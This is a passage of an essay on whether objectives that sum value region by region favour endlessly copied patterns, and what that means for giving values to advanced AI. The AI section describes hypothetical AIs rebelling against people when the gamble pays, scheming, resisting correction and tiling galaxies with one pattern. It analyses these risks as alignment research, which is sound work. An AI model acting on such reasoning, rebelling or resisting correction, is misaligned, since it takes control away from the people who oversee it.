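Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid this, but the value of good things would still be capped, so a tiny chance of sufficiently vast suffering could outweigh the best possible future. MacAskill also argues that any objective with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem if we maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. One option adds a barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the universe in the second case is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives add almost no further badness, and the option has a higher expected value than doing nothing. This shows that the problem is widespread, but that is a weak defence of the limit if we could choose an objective without one.

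### When most of the world is out of reach

Some global objectives start to behave like sums when the world is large. Tarsney and Thomas divide a world into a foreground, which our choice affects, and a background, which is the same whatever we do. Suppose we can create either 10 people with welfare 8 or 100 people with welfare 5. With no background, average utilitarianism prefers the 10. Now add a background of Z people whose average welfare is zero. The two averages become

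80/(10 + Z) and 500/(100 + Z).

The second is higher as soon as Z reaches 8. As Z grows further, the two denominators become almost equal, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the totals, 80 and 500. If the background's average welfare is c instead of zero, the comparison approaches critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of c.

When the foreground is tiny compared with the background, how much a new life changes the value of the world barely depends on what else we add, so we can approximate the total change by adding up the changes from each life. This is like zooming in on a smooth curve until it looks straight. Tarsney and Thomas prove that several egalitarian theories come to agree with prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to the worse off.

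They also found an exception, a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the weight on each person's welfare by a fixed factor below 1 at every step up. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and there are already at least 86 people with welfare 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and another at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above so many others that her welfare hardly counts. This theory also approaches a separable limit, but that limit gives absolute priority to the worse off and isn't an ordinary sum.

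Real backgrounds are probably large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹⁷ animals with welfare have lived on Earth, counting only mammals since the dinosaurs died out. They calculate that the whole universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilisations arise independently throughout it, at least 99 per cent of them would be in the background whatever we do.

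The theorems cover theories that rank worlds by welfare levels alone, but the same reasoning applies to a preference for variety if its value changes smoothly with the number of copies of each pattern. Under the square-root objective, the planner with 100 regions to fill should make only As if the background holds a million copies of each pattern. If the background holds 4 million As instead of a million, she should make only Bs, which makes the whole world slightly more varied but leaves her part with only one pattern.

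Agents with global objectives can also be manipulated. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda, who can exchange messages but not visit. The Andromedans could make the average utilitarians behave like total utilitarians by creating huge numbers of small animals with welfare near zero and sending proof. Someone who wanted us to stop making As could fill another galaxy with As.

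### If every pattern already exists

In an infinite universe, every pattern may already exist infinitely many times. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, asks whether such repetition would be worth anything. He imagines a goldfish that swims identical laps of a ring-shaped pool, enjoying each one and forgetting it before the next. Stopping the fish would deprive it of something good, however many laps it has swum, so Schwitzgebel concludes that repeats add value, though perhaps less than the first time.

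The simplest version of the Saturation View can't accommodate this in an infinite world. It has one advantage over the plain total. Adding a few very different lives to infinitely many copies of one good life makes the world better, whereas the total is infinite either way. But a place in the landscape with infinite intensity is fully lit, and nothing more can brighten it. If the whole landscape is fully lit, no good life we create improves the world. MacAskill concedes that this "may well be the world we live in", and that even if it isn't, we could hardly expect to light a place that no other civilisation has reached.

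One response is to accept that such a world is already perfect as far as good experiences go. MacAskill leans towards a repair that uses hyperreal numbers. These extend the ordinary numbers with infinite ones and with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If the intensity at some place is an infinite number H and the curve is x/(x + 1), one more unit of welfare raises the illumination by

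1 / ((H + 1) × (H + 2)).

This is infinitesimal but positive, so another good life always makes the world better.

To compare infinite numbers, the method needs an ultrafilter, a technical device that settles comparisons between infinite sequences that ordinary arithmetic leaves open. Different ultrafilters can give different answers, and none seems to be the right choice. MacAskill follows a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord and counts a comparison as settled only when all ultrafilters agree. He argues that the problem is small, because worlds keep their ordinary values and the hyperreals only break ties. But if the landscape is already full, every choice we make from now on is such a tie. We could still say that a good life is better than none, and that a happier life is better than a less happy one of the same type, but whether jazz or blues would add more could depend on which of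 two infinities is larger.

The size of the difference also matters. With the soft curve from the table, the value of extra welfare in a very full place is proportional to 1/x¹¹. If A is twice as common as B, a unit of welfare in a B adds 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much as a unit in an A. One B with welfare 1 would then add about 20 times as much as one A with welfare 100, provided both light equally large areas. Few people who like variety want to give up that much welfare for it.

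The repair also wouldn't bring variety to the part of the universe we control. Our finite additions can't noticeably change an infinite background, so each type would have a practically fixed score and the tiling proof would apply again. We would maximize the objective by filling our share with whichever type scores highest.

### Two planners who both want variety

A planner could avoid the background by judging only the part of the world she can affect. Tarsney and Thomas show how this can go wrong with two average utilitarians who each count only people alive from the time of their own choice onwards. The first must create either a person with welfare 0, who will be gone when the second chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live later. The second must then create either three people with welfare 5 each or one person with welfare 6.

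If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second ignores that person and creates the one at 6, for an average of 3 by the first planner's count. If the first creates the person at −1, the second creates the three at 5 to dilute the bad life, for an average of 3.5. So the first planner deliberately creates the worse life. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, since that averages 3.75 for the first planner and 5 for the second.

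When the objective rewards variety, the more likely failure is that every planner makes the same thing. Suppose two planners each fill half the world with either pattern A, worth 10 to the planner who makes it, or pattern B, worth 9. Each planner also gains 0.8 if the halves differ. The table gives the first planner's result, then the second's.

| | Second makes A | Second makes B |
|---|---|---|
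| First makes A | 10 and 10 | 10.8 and 9.8 |
| First makes B | 9.8 and 10.8 | 9 and 9 |

Each planner does better by making A, whatever the other does, so both make A and get 10. If they took turns making B, each would average 10.3. Variety is therefore a public good, because everyone benefits from it no matter who provides it. If there were 100 planners and each gained 0.8 once any one of them made B, the planner who made it would lose 0.2 on balance and the other 99 would gain 79.2 in total. Even so, no planner would have a selfish reason to make B.

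Planners in distant galaxies can't talk to each other, so they can't sign a contract or pay the volunteer. Even if they all want the best result for the whole, they still have to work out who should make what. Two planners who reason exactly alike will reach the same answer and make the same pattern. They can break the symmetry by choosing at random, but their choices will often match, as two independent answers from a language model often do. Even with the best probabilities, their expected total is 20.11, compared with 20 if both make A and 20.6 if they make different patterns.

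Random choice works much better with many planners. If a million of them each chose one pattern at random, with probabilities matching the best proportions for the whole world, the actual proportions would usually be within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best ones. When there are only a few patterns, it is even simpler for each planner to fill her own share of the world with the best mixture, which gives the whole world that mixture without any communication between planners.

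This fails when the list of patterns is too long for any one share to cover. Suppose there are 10²⁴ equally valuable types of life, and 10,000 civilisations with room for 10²⁰ types each. Together they have just enough room for every type. If they all start at the top of the same list, they all make the same types and cover only 0.01 per cent of it. If each picks its types at random, they cover about 63 per cent, and it would take about 46,000 civilisations picking this way to cover 99 per cent.

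To do better than chance, the civilisations would need something that differs from place to place, such as their position among the galaxies, and a common rule for turning it into a section of the list of types. A civilisation that guessed the rule wrongly would get a more or less arbitrary section, which is no worse than picking at random. But this all assumes that they share the same list, and civilisations with different similarity measures would not agree on what the types are.

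## What follows for giving values to an advanced AI?

If machines do most of the work of filling distant galaxies, the objectives people give them may decide how varied the result is. Writers on AI risk worried about this long before tailcalled's note. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever.

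### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values steers it. Human value has many parts, and he thinks losing a single part can ruin the whole. For example, a mind that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into experience machines, and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a splendid civilisation with no conscious beings in it.

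A designer could correct the mistake about consciousness by setting the local score to zero for any region without it. Boredom is harder to restore this way, because a local score can penalise monotony within a region but can't reflect how often the same region occurs elsewhere. The mind Yudkowsky describes goes wrong because its list of values is incomplete, but completing the list wouldn't prevent repetition if the mind still scored each region separately.

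The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports an objection from the AI risk researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. Grace doubts that it is so hard to do better than a future that replays one experience. Someone describing a face in writing might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has seen many faces makes smaller mistakes, and most of the faces it produces look like faces. A system that learnt about good futures from examples might make similarly small mistakes.

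One critic answered that nobody has yet asked such a system for the most facelike image possible. A face generator samples from a distribution, so it produces a new face each time, whereas a system that maximises a face score produces the same image each time, even if the score contains no mistakes.

If teachers rate one life or one scene at a time, the system learns a local score, and more ratings of the same kind won't show it how good a thousand such lives are together. To teach that, the teachers would have to compare whole worlds, such as Variety and Homogeneity, and people disagree about those comparisons.

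### How much does the omission cost?

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for Yudkowsky's claim is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Suppose an AI maximises an objective that differs slightly from the true one. The two may rise and fall together among ordinary options, but a very capable AI searches a far larger set, where this correlation may break down. A top score on the wrong objective would then be no evidence of true value, and we should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says this argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

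We can calculate how much value is lost if an AI's objective omits a preference for variety. Suppose the AI scores each region correctly and maximises the plain sum, but n copies of a pattern of quality q are really worth only q × √n. If there are k equally good patterns and plenty of regions, a world filled with one of them has 1/√k of the best possible value. If n copies are instead worth q × n^0.9, the fraction is 1/k^0.1.

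| Number of equally good patterns | Value achieved with one pattern, if n copies are worth q × √n | Value achieved with one pattern, if n copies are worth q × n^0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 25% |

The same omission can therefore lose a tenth of the possible value or nearly all of it. Even the worst case here is full of excellent lives, unlike a random arrangement of matter, and a thousandth of an enormous maximum may still be worth far more than the world today.

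Choosing variety when only total welfare matters may be a less serious mistake than the reverse. In the example with three people, Variety has a total welfare of 285 and Homogeneity 300, so Variety still achieves 95 per cent of the maximum. A planner who doesn't know which view is right therefore has some reason to lean towards variety, though less if different lives take many more resources to create than copies.

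In a follow-up to his draft, MacAskill concludes more pessimistically that, on the Saturation View, a future of utter joy and great diversity could still miss most of the possible value. His example is a future with many kinds of human-inspired life but no alien-like or AI forms. If the human-inspired types made up 1 per cent of the landscape's value and contributed nothing to the rest, the world could not exceed 1 per cent of its maximum value, however many such lives it contained.

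So if the Saturation View is right, the best future is a narrow target, but that doesn't mean most near misses are bad. Grace can accept that the target is narrow, because she thinks an imperfectly aligned AI might still produce a future that people would recognise as a wondrous utopia, just not the best one they could have imagined after thousands of years of thought.

### Putting boredom back

The obvious repair is to add a preference for variety, but Yudkowsky has described how awkward boredom is to specify. According to a summary of his 2009 essay on the subject, reproduced by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but do want to get bored with playing the same video game level over and over. They also don't want a change in the shade of the pixels to turn it into a new game.

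The pixel example shows the familiar problem that a planner can exploit the similarity measure with trivial changes. The breathing example raises a different problem, because even with a perfect similarity measure, the designer has to decide which repetitions matter. An AI that discounted all repetitions equally might redesign people so that no two breathed the same way.

The designer has to balance the preference for variety with a good score for each pattern, because novelty isn't enough by itself. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating cycle, and random static is always changing, but few people would want a universe of either.

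### Dividing the universe

Another proposal is to give no single objective control of everything. Carlsmith suggests that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one agent becoming dictator of the reachable universe and optimising as hard as it can. People have never shared a utility function, and they live together partly through checks and balances. But he doubts that dividing power is enough. He imagines a future shared among AIs that maximise staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies, and asks how much better it would be than a future with only one of them.

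If every party has a local objective, each fills its own share with its own best pattern. Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion galaxies, divided equally among 8 billion people, would give each person 2.5 galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, someone whose best pattern was the size of a solar system would have room for about 250 billion copies. The universe could contain billions of different patterns, even though a single galaxy might contain only one.

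Trade can make the universe more uniform again. Suppose two parties share 100 regions equally and value three patterns as follows.

| Pattern | Score for the first party | Score for the second party |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

Without a deal, the first party makes 50 As and the second makes 50 Bs, so each gets 500. If they fill all 100 regions with C, each gets 700. Both should agree to the deal, which replaces two patterns with one. More generally, any weighted sum of local objectives is another local objective, so the tiling proof applies to it too.

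Not every bargain ends with a single pattern. If C scored only 4 for each party, they would keep to A and B. A bargain is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse. An argument much like the one about shared budgets shows that, apart from whole-number remainders, k parties with local objectives can reach any efficient bargain with at most k patterns. For there to be more variety than that, at least one party has to want it, and that party would be giving something up to provide a public good.

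A stricter rule would allow only plans that every party accepts, so one opponent of tiling could block it. But supporters of tiling would have a veto too. Carlsmith says various friends of his endorse repeating the best experience, although he admits that his social circle is unusual.

Dividing power has other advantages. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that if small differences in values were disastrous, population growth would be bad for everyone already here, because it adds people with different values. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This argument seems right for a world in which people depend on one another's work, but it is less reassuring about a future in which each party can do everything in its own galaxies without help.

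### Wanting less

Forethought's work on risk-averse AIs (2026) proposes AIs with diminishing returns to resources, so that each extra unit matters less to them than the last. Suppose an AI will receive 25 regions if it cooperates with people. If it rebels, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting 100 regions and otherwise gets none. An AI whose utility is the number of regions it controls expects 40 from rebellion and 25 from cooperation, so it rebels. If its utility is the square root of that number, rebellion is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and cooperation is worth 5, so it cooperates.

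If its odds of success were better than even, this AI would rebel too. Forethought is concerned with earlier AIs that might fail, and accepts that the case is different for AIs powerful enough to be nearly certain of success. The example shows that a plain sum is dangerous for a reason unrelated to dullness. Every further region counts as much as the first, so large gambles are attractive.

But diminishing returns of this kind don't make what the AI builds any more varied. Suppose it can fill each of 100 regions with pattern A, worth 10, or pattern B, worth 9.

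| World | Square root of the total score | Quality times the square root of each count, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 As | 31.6 | 100 |
| 50 As and 50 Bs | 30.8 | 134 |

The square root of a total ranks worlds exactly as the total does, so the best world is still all A. The objective is now technically global, because the square root of a sum is not a sum of local scores. Variety becomes worthwhile only if returns diminish separately for each pattern. An AI with that objective would also be cautious, since a world 100 times larger would be worth only ten times as much to it.

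An AI whose utility stopped rising at some fixed amount would have no reason to fill further regions with its favourite pattern, but it might still find another use for them. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter worries about AIs that complete a task and then use up the world's resources checking that they measured the result correctly.

The commenters also discuss quantilizers, which limit how hard an AI searches rather than how much it wants. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent of a set of plausible plans. If few plausible plans consist of endless copies, it will seldom choose such a plan. But if it made a separate draw for each region, the result would be tailcalled's samples from a distribution. One person who co-wrote Forethought's proposal considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

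### Deciding later

Perhaps nobody should choose a final objective yet. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on two options. One is to build an AI with exactly the goals humanity would have after ideal reflection, and let it optimise the galaxies without further human input. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. With a corrigible AI, people could stop the copying when they noticed and disliked it. They might be slow to notice, because the first few copies of an excellent town would look like good planning.

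Grace thinks a lot depends on how fast AI gains influence. If this happens gradually, the question is whether people can correct AI's mistakes faster than its influence grows. She points out that many powerful things, including corporations, already have aims that don't match most people's, and that law and social pressure restrain them to some extent. Preventing permanent decisions also leaves time to find out whether the value of a good life falls with each copy.

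But the people who decide later will face the same choice, and they may still disagree after reflection. Carlsmith calls the hope that nearly everyone would converge a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He cites Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems agree in familiar cases and diverge in extreme ones. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity, but Alexander suggests that, taken to the extreme, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious view would mean everyone singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

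People agree more easily on abstract aims. A pizza lover and a seafood lover can both support a world where everybody has tasty food, and people with very different ideals might all endorse "flourishing". They could still disagree about a universe of copies, because the word doesn't specify whether a second identical life adds as much flourishing as the first.

### Ideals that are not totals

Some people reject the idea of scoring the contents of space and time. *A formula for fun* claims that almost every proposal about what a good future should maximise is a mathematical operation on a single field of "fun" spread over all beings, places and moments. A commenter calls this "completely false" as a description of good futures in general, though perhaps partly saved by the word "maximise", and says that deontology, virtue ethics, liberalism, traditionalism and religious views, among others,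 would fit it only in a contrived way.

Deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have better results, shows the difficulty. Suppose somebody can prevent five murders by committing one. A sum that subtracts a point for each murder is higher if they commit the murder. Someone who believes in a right not to be killed refuses anyway, and scoring larger regions doesn't account for this, because the right is a limit on what each person may do, not another quantity to promote. We could still invent a utility function for that person, as we can for any behaviour, but it would just record the refusals.

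Liberalism conflicts more with having a planner than with adding up regional goodness. The tiling proof assumes that somebody can put any pattern into any region. If people are entitled to choose their own lives, nobody has that power, even if filling the universe with copies would give the highest total. This rules out imposing one pattern on everyone, but people could still freely choose the same life.

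The commenter also mentions a form of preference utilitarianism on which it matters whether people get what they want, not just whether they feel satisfied. A composer may want to write something that nobody else has written. If a copy of her in another galaxy writes the same symphony, neither gets that wish, so the score for each region depends on what the other contains. A planner could avoid the problem by creating only people who don't care about originality, so this view gives a reason against copying but doesn't rule it out.

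According to the commenter, the picture is contrived even for most utilitarians who care only about welfare. A person's happiness isn't a sum over her cells or atoms, and in principle a being could be as large as a galaxy and have happiness that isn't a sum over its parts. This is a good objection to summing value over small regions, but it doesn't affect a sum over whole beings. The best world might then be many copies of one happy, galaxy-sized being.

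The commenter also raises a more damaging problem for any planner, which is that some views reject dividing history into a period of working out what is good and a period of putting the answer into practice. On these views, a worthwhile life, or the life of a society, consists partly in continuing to choose and revise its projects. An AI that calculated the perfect future and then built it would therefore leave out something valuable, whether the result was repetitive or varied.

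### Events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski questions an assumption that local and global objectives share. He describes a common view in which a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a computable rule that gives each world a number. If people care about beauty or consciousness, the rule has to include a way to identify them from the arrangement of quarks.

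Demski prefers to start from what an agent can think about. He uses a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utilities belong to events, such as "people settle other galaxies", and no complete description of a world is necessary. The utility of an event A must be an average over the ways it could turn out:

U(A) = P(B given A) × U(A and B) + P(not B given A) × U(A and not B).

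Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the settled galaxies will differ greatly from one another, an outcome an agent values at 100, and a 75 per cent chance that they will be very similar, which it values at 40. The expected value of settling them is then 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55. The agent can calculate this without scoring individual regions.

Requiring utility to be computable also rules out some preferences for variety. In Demski's example, a history has utility 10 if someone presses a certain button on any day and −10 if nobody ever does. A program that reads the history day by day can return 10 when it reaches a day on which the button is pressed. If the button is never pressed, the program reads forever and never returns −10. A preference for a particular form of life to exist at some time in an endless future is also uncomputable, because no finite stretch of history proves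 that it will never appear.

A sum of local scores avoids this trouble if the scores are bounded and later regions count for less and less, because the program can then ignore the distant future with only a small error. Requiring utility functions to be computable therefore favours some sums over some preferences for variety. In Demski's framework, the agent only needs a probability that the missing form of life will appear, which it can update over time.

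A critical reviewer of the essay agrees that defining utility on physical worlds causes a real problem, because an agent's understanding of physics may change. But the reviewer thinks the framework offers at best a hint of a solution, since Demski would still have to specify the language of the events and how an agent revises its values. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute.

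Valuing events doesn't prevent tiling either. An agent that values each event by the number of paperclips it would expect if the event happened satisfies Demski's formula. But the framework also allows other goals, because nobody has to build a preference for variety out of scores for regions.

### One of the biggest obstacles to alignment?

Current AI training counts against tailcalled's ranking. Developers train chatbots on judgements of their behaviour rather than giving them a formula for the worth of a universe, and some also write down principles for them to follow. Developers can state principles about honesty, or about people's right to make their own choices, without dividing the world into regions. Training does add up scores, but for answers and actions rather than for regions of the universe.

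Making a system hold any chosen objective is a separate and possibly harder problem. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that training produces minds that care about odd correlates of the training signal rather than what their makers train them to care about. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, but their descendants ended up liking ice cream. If this is right, a developer with the perfect global objective might still be unable to give it to an AI. The AI might also acquire a local objective that nobody chose, since paperclips and many other odd things are easy to add up across regions.

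The good behavior of today's chatbots is only limited reassurance about advanced AI. *Foom & Doom 2* accepts that current language models generally seem nice and that this is probably not a cover for scheming, but argues that the theoretical reasons to expect scheming will apply much more to future AIs. Similar caution is reasonable about repetition, because a model that follows written principles in conversation has not yet been in a position to fill a galaxy with one pattern.

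Tailcalled's claim is more convincing about theory. Reinforcement learning researchers usually represent a goal as a sum of rewards, and many writers on the long-term future represent the good as a sum of welfare. LessWrong's reference page *Utility Functions* says that utility functions describe individual people badly because human drives aren't coherent. It adds that they may still help in understanding AI systems, since a system that became increasingly hard to exploit should eventually behave much as if it had one. If so, researchers will keep using utility functions to model advanced AI, and sums are the easiest kind to work with.

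If an AI wrongly valued the world by adding up regional goodness, developers would also find this hard to detect. The Saturation View and the plain total lead to almost the same choices until there are far more similar lives than any trial on Earth could produce. Developers could ask an AI to choose between Variety and Homogeneity, but its answer might not match what it would do if it controlled a galaxy.

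The mistake of valuing each region separately would do its full damage only if an AI gained control of a large part of the universe, held the objective its makers intended and kept it permanently. Today developers struggle to give an AI the objective they intend, so it is hard to rank this mistake among their biggest obstacles. It would matter much more if they learnt to give an AI exactly the objective they wrote down. They would then have to decide how the value of one region depends on the others before making that objective permanent.
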